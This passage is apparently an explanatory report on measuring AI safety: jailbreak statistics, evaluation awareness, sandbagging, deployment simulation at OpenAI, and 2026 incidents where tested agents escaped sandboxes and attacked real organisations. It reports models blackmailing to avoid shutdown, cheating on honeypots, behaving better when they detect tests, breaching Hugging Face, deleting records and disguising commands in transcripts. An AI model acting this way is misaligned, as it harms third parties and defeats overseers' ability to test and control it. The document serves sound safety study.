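A conversation gives the attacker more tries as well as the chance to adapt. Single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 must have succeeded a little under 3% of the time. Five independent tries at that rate would succeed about 13% of the time, so repetition alone might account for around half of its 25% rate in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate on single messages but the lowest of all in conversation, about 8%, so the conversation test was not simply a harder version of the single-message test.

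The conversation rates are also much less precise. If each conversation counts as one trial, a rate of 25% has a 95% interval of about ±9 points, and the differences among the Claude models could be due to chance. Counting each attack separately would give a narrower interval, but five attacks in the same conversation aren't independent.

In December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical or biological weapons at 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps its prompts private so they stay out of training data, and it tests every model the same way, so these figures can reasonably be compared with one another. They can't be compared with Cisco's, because GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% and GPT-5.4's 25% come from tests that differ in subject, number of tries and grader, as well as in the model.

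An attack success rate of 1.4% per attempt is also less reassuring than it looks. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker making 100 of them would have a 76% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because a few effective jailbreaks may account for most of the successes, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

### How far a clean result should move opinion

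The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate. Kaur's calculation instead shows how strongly a clean result favours one belief about the model over another. Suppose the model fails either at rate $p_1$ or at a lower rate $p_0$. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is in the two cases:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda$ is 0.073, so the safer model is 13.7 times as likely to produce a clean result. Kaur expresses this as 3.8 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A clean result should therefore raise someone's confidence that the model is the safer one from 50% to 93%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result provides only 0.4 bits and should raise that confidence from 50% to 56%.

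| Rates compared | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.4 bits | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits | 46,049 |

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, but these figures follow from a simple formula. Existing benchmarks are therefore big enough to detect common faults but far too small to detect rare ones.

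In Kaur's comparison at the 1% level, a test with no failures and a test with one failure both favour the safer model, because the two rates predict 5.2 and 2.6 failures in 520 prompts. The clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence, but this doesn't mean it could outweigh a failure, since both results point the same way. At the 0.1% level, a single failure favours the less safe model and carries 0.6 bits of evidence, more than a clean test does. One reproduced example is enough to show that the model can produce something dangerous, while no number of refusals proves that it can't.

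The same formula works for a red team, with $p_1$ and $p_0$ as its chances of success against an unsafe model and a safe one. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing provides 3.2 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at the 0.1% level. If it breaks 90% of both, finding nothing provides no evidence, because that result is equally likely whether the model is safe or unsafe. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a high attack success rate doesn't make a team's clean result informative.

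Kaur also warns against counting each message as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or from a different random starting point.

### Tests with a known answer

To estimate how often a team would find a real fault, developers need a model that is known to have one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained it to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

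The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it comes from only four teams. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and one failure in one attempt is compatible with a rate as high as 95%. All four teams examined the same model, so the exercise can't show how they would do with a different fault.

A developer could run a similar test for a fault it fears. It might train a copy of its model to reassure people with urgent symptoms, then give reviewers either that copy or the unaltered model without telling them which. Suppose eight of ten teams find the fault in the altered copy, and one of ten reports it in the unaltered model. If another equally skilled team then reviews the release candidate and doesn't report the fault, that result is $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ times as likely if the candidate lacks the fault as if it has it. With only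 ten teams, however, the true detection rate could be as low as 44%, which would reduce the factor to 1.6.

Some reviewers need to test the unaltered model, because a team that reports the fault in every model would otherwise appear to detect it perfectly. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous ability but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, since a developer can plant only what it has thought of. The measured detection rate will also be too high if the real model behaves better when it recognises a test and the altered copy does not.

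### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling but would still occur in use. One way to measure them is to sample from a model that fails more often, then correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it writes. They draw answers $x_i$ from the unsafe version $q$ and estimate the original model's failure rate as

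$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the original model and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples and could measure rates of about 1 in 10,000 with 500.

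Using an unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the original fails requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader, and the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use an unsafe version. It samples from the original and periodically shifts effort towards half-written answers that look likely to end in the rare failure.

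An accurate failure rate for one request can be a poor guide to the rate for a reworded version. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 innocent ways. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure rate was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting, from a small sample of requests, how often the worst request in a large collection will produce a failure. The method measures each sampled request's probability $p$ of producing the failure, converts it to the score $-\log(-\log p)$, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. Statistical theory suggests that the highest score should rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100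 requests produces the failure once in a million tries ($10^{-6}$), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). If the scores stay on a straight line, every tenfold increase in requests cuts the exponent by a third, as it did from −6 to −4. The worst of 10,000 requests would then produce the failure about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because that takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the model would fail on the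 worst request more than half the time.

Feng and colleagues forecast what happens when an attacker keeps trying. They assume that the chance of success varies from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that succeed within $n$ tries, the share within a larger number $N$ is then approximately

$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

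where $\alpha$ comes from the spread of results in the small test. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, about 80% should succeed within 1,000. In their experiments, forecasts for 1,000 tries from 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. Either is far better than the 12 points of a simple baseline. But the formula implies that every request succeeds eventually, so it will overestimate the risk at very large numbers of tries if a model never complies with some requests.

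All these forecasts, like those from ordinary traffic, assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who notices that one wording nearly worked will send more like it, so a forecast based on randomly chosen wordings will be too low.

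## Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

A model can behave differently in tests than in use because test prompts differ from what users write, and because the model may detect that it is being tested.

A model may behave differently in a test because the prompts differ from real ones or because it detects the test. Suppose a tester writes a tidy message giving a man's age, his chest tightness and when it comes on. A real user might mention the tightness in passing, after ten messages about his training plan, and blame the gym. The model could give the real user worse advice even if it didn't recognize the tidy message as a test. If the tester instead copies the real conversation word for word but leaves a file named "eval_cases" where the model can see it, a model that detects the file might answer more carefully than it would for a real user.

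### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers measure it in three main ways:

- detection, in which a model reads a finished conversation and judges whether it came from a test or from real use
- verbalised awareness, in which a monitor searches the tested model's chain of thought for statements that it is in a test
- metagaming, in which a monitor searches for reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader will reward

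Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 team used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

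Li and colleagues then built a new set of 746 transcripts and tested 12 models on it. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer scored highest.

Whether a model says it is being tested depends heavily on how the question is worded. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked what had motivated the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the interaction came from. Asking may also prompt a model to look for signs of a test that it would otherwise have ignored. Li and colleagues therefore treat detection when asked as an upper bound on spontaneous awareness, provided the model answers honestly.

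How often a model mentions being tested is closer to a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing that down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview during behavioural tests and found that in about 29% of transcripts the model suspected a test but wrote nothing about it in its chain of thought. Anthropic picks the main case studies in its audits from transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test, and acknowledges that this is far from enough.

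Researchers can also look for test awareness directly in a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on these activations could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but the result doesn't prove that the models use it. The classifier may have picked up tidy formatting or some other feature that happens to accompany tests.

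### Does awareness change behaviour?

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that Anthropic then switched off internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model threatened blackmail in some of these runs, so its good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising the test. However, interfering with a model's internal activity can disrupt its judgement generally, so this explanation is convincing only if switching off unrelated patterns doesn't have the same effect.

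A simpler experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) tried this with a honeypot, a task with an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers one task and one added line, which peralice chose because it seemed the most revealing.

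Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 across a set of honeypots. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that the two models were about equally dishonest outside the honeypots. A developer relying on honeypots alone would have concluded that the new model was far more honest.

Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. It may take more risks if it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, or use its knowledge of the test to get a better score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

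To correct a test result for awareness, a developer needs to know how often awareness affects the model and in which direction. Suppose awareness affects a share $a$ of test runs, and the model misbehaves at rate $m$ in the rest, as it would in real use. Even if it behaves perfectly whenever awareness affects it, the measured rate is still $(1-a)m$. The test therefore understates the true rate by a factor of at most

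$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This is the share of audit transcripts in which internal readings connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. With $a$ at 0.43, the true rate would be at most 1.75 times the measured one. With $a$ at 0.99, it could be 100 times as high.

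The bound assumes that the readings catch every case and that awareness is equally common in all scenarios. If the model most often suspects a test in the scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave most, the error could be much larger. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

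### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities could let it avoid the safeguards that a high score would trigger. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's concerns in its August 2026 Risk Report. A person could instruct a model to underperform, or the model could choose to, for instance to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

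Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview for sandbagging by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 test transcripts. According to *Sandbagging*, a third-party digest, the grader looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpfulness. For biology, Anthropic tested a variant trained only to be helpful, because the ordinary model's refusals would have lowered the scores. Such grading can catch clumsy sandbagging, but it would probably miss a deliberate error that looks like an honest mistake. Briefly retraining the model on the subject, as in tests for lost abilities, is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on finding signs of sandbagging in the transcripts.

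Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe misalignment across many situations would very likely have been noticed. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the evidence against covert abilities comes largely from evaluations, which a model with those abilities might recognise.

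Anthropic holds that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that awareness would undermine the assessment much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. He has a point, because such a model would have the strongest motive to behave well in a test. He still agrees that widespread misalignment in Anthropic's current models would probably have come to light.

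METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR has also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions.

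Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to incidents in its cybersecurity tests, which increased its uncertainty. It is also trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's recent system cards describe scenarios built from real internal transcripts.

### Replaying real conversations

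OpenAI has gone further and replaced the test writer's prompts with a random sample of real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
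2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast for real use.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

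If a man asked the old model about chest tightness last month, after sending ten messages about training, the new model would now answer the same question as he worded it, with those ten messages before it.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover those uses.

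For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, and the other nine included inventing facts and misstating what a tool had returned. The researchers finalized their forecasts of how often these faults would occur before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

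### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's system cards already report results on "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers compared simulation with these prompts on faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all tracked faults, including those the challenging prompts don't cover, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of this size.

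Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change each time. Without these three cases, simulation would lead by only 9 correct predictions to 7, out of 10. Still, missing a real change because every model passes is a weakness of a hand-picked test.

The forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were more uneven. These are some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

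| Fault | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. But their forecast of how often it would occur in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

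Williams and colleagues had preregistered (publicly committed to in advance) a comparison with a very simple rival, the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. If a fault occurs $K$ times in $N$ replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and lower scores are better. Simulation had the better score on 11 of 20 faults, but its average was slightly worse, so the study gives no evidence that it beats the simple assumption overall ($p$ = 0.66). The average depends heavily on the most common faults. Simulation gained most on lying about tools, which had tripled, and lost about as much on fabricated facts.

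It did better than the simple assumption on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but on only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which rates will change, which makes this result less useful.

Across 60 pairs of a fault and a model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some faults are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 faults, the real rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

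A developer could forecast the new model's real rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. Any distortion that changes both simulated rates by the same factor cancels. For hate speech, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, and the old model, GPT-5.2, had a real rate of 17.8. The combined forecast is 31.2, which is closer to the new model's real rate of 39.0 than either 25.1 or 17.8. Across the nine faults with published figures for both simulated models, the typical error (the geometric mean) would have fallen from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39. This improvement is small and was calculated after the real rates were known, so the method needs testing on another release.

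After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their calculations. Correcting them made simulation look worse in both comparisons. The $p$-value for its advantage over rate estimates from the challenging prompts rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers no longer treat that result as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users have started having different conversations, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. If $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the fault rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4)$ is the real rate, then

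$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first fraction is the effect of using older conversations and the second is the effect of the artificial environment. If these were 2 and ½, they would cancel, and the forecast would be perfect by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this, and forecasts for later models will show whether the fix was enough.

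Using older conversations caused smaller errors, which newer conversations might reduce. The rate of the typical fault varied more during a single model's deployment than between models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these deployments, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation.

### Does the model notice the simulation?

The researchers applied all three measures of awareness to GPT-5.2. They also used GPT-5.2 as the detector, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning included obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

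Metagaming occurred in 62–76% of runs in alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. Statements by GPT-5.2 that it was in a test appeared in 1.2–26.8% of alignment test runs and 0.018% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

This was the easiest case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model continues conversations that contain another model's replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the original replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations looked. Replacing up to nine of the final messages hardly reduced this. The differences they report are mainly between developers, so replaying conversations from OpenAI's models is probably less of a problem for OpenAI than it would be for another company.

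### Simulating tools

Testers can replay a chat using only its text, but an agent's next step also depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Recreating them all may be impossible, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by its own employees. The simulator had the tool results from the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this extra material. With all of the material, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would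 produce.

The simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might detect differences that this one missed. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions gave more direct evidence, producing rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This tests the simulated environment, but not how well the method predicts a different model's behaviour.

Developers can test a product that has few past conversations by simulating the users as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at Nubank, a bank whose chat agent handles card deliveries in Brazil. One model plays customers, who respond to whatever the agent says, and simulated tools stand in for the bank's systems. For each of four versions of the agent, the team compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones, and the simulated and real scores were highly correlated.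 Four versions are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but Nubank only needs to find versions worth trying with real customers. Simulated users may also never mention details that real users would, such as a patient's chest tightness, a problem that replaying real conversations avoids.

### Testing on public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it agreed to share their conversations in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three newer models each wrote the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

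Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the higher rate of a fault, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. When the graders lost access to it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

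An outside group could use WildChat to look for large differences between companies' models, but not to certify that a fault is rare. WildChat might predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because the original conversations were with OpenAI's models. The comparison covered chat only, so a public set of agent sessions would need its own check.

### What the simulation can miss

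A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Oversampling risky conversations, as in the methods for estimating rare failures, would help find faults that conversations with the old model can trigger, but not faults in abilities that only the new model has.

The audit's sensitivity is also uncertain. It found no new kind of fault in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, which the researchers take as evidence that none occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000. This assumes that the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times. The only known fault available to test that assumption was calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

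Each replay also stops after one reply. If the new model reassures the man about his chest, the replay ends before he can ask whether he should carry on training. In preliminary experiments, longer replays did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But some faults, such as encouraging a user's delusions, tend to develop over several turns.

A forecast can appear accurate even when the graders are wrong, because the same graders label the conversations before and after release. If they mistake a kind but dangerous answer for a good one both times, the predicted and observed rates can still match. To identify deceptive behaviour, the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought to reveal its intentions, and future models' reasoning may not reveal them.

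All the researchers worked at OpenAI. They studied OpenAI's models, used graders built on an OpenAI model, and drew on conversations that outsiders can't inspect. Their preregistration and their reporting of failures make the results more credible, but a full replication requires another developer's conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts and the later checks in system cards. Readers could then see how often a company's forecasts had been right before relying on the next one.

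## Can the tests themselves do harm?

Replaying a chat carries little risk, because the model only writes text that no user will act on. Tests of dangerous abilities are riskier. To find out the most a model could do for an attacker, evaluators switch off its normal safeguards, give it tools for running programs and set it a goal to pursue for hours. They often do this before anyone knows how the model behaves when the goal is hard to reach. Anthropic notes that tests of hacking ability also favour persistence and finding ways round obstacles. Evaluators run these tests thousands of times, so even a rare fault has many chances to occur.

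In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took harmful actions against real people and organisations, which none of the evaluators had intended.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In July 2026, OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, both in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet.

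The sandboxes relied on a shared service that had undiscovered security flaws. Some tasks were also impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but wasn't running them on these evaluations.

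According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and used the accounts of several Hugging Face users. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

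Early reports, such as one in The Decoder, said that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to check their method too. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company made repairs after an outage in early July and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next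 day.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, as The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Claude on the open internet

After OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own test records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. All three happened in hacking exercises that an outside partner had built for pre-release tests. Claude's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

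Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

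Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter to the company that the earliest of the first three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth went undetected for about seven months.

The first three incidents involved six test runs out of about 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's original search, or about one bad run in 23,500. At that rate, 520 runs would have about a 2% chance of including a bad run. The rate among runs that had internet access could be much higher, because the search covered every transcript in which Anthropic thought access was possible. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other incident as severe.

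### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, from a comparison of two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises). AISI left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who still refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says some attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped only by human vigilance.

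Mistakes in some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. The instructions also didn't forbid deceiving real people, which AISI had thought unnecessary for models with alignment training. General security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. A gap this large would seldom arise by chance in independent runs, but it is more likely to in runs linked this way.

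### A bad environment or a faulty model?

Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The company still believes proper isolation would have prevented them. OpenAI's follow-up tests also suggest that the environment strongly affects how models behave. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

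By September Anthropic had changed its mind about the models. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the results of individual commands without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about the consequences.

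Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Models also behave differently in the same environment. In a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. Still, the amount of harm depends on both the environment and the model.

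METR investigated the OpenAI incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, and the findings also support both explanations. Agents usually started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible, but many then joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. Some refused to take part.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, because the agents recorded in them had learned to disguise some of their commands. OpenAI could redact the report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access for an investigation of its own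 incidents, initially for eight weeks.

Training probably contributed to the models' faults. OpenAI found that cheating by probing test infrastructure grew more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models behaved much less badly. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

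### Containing a test

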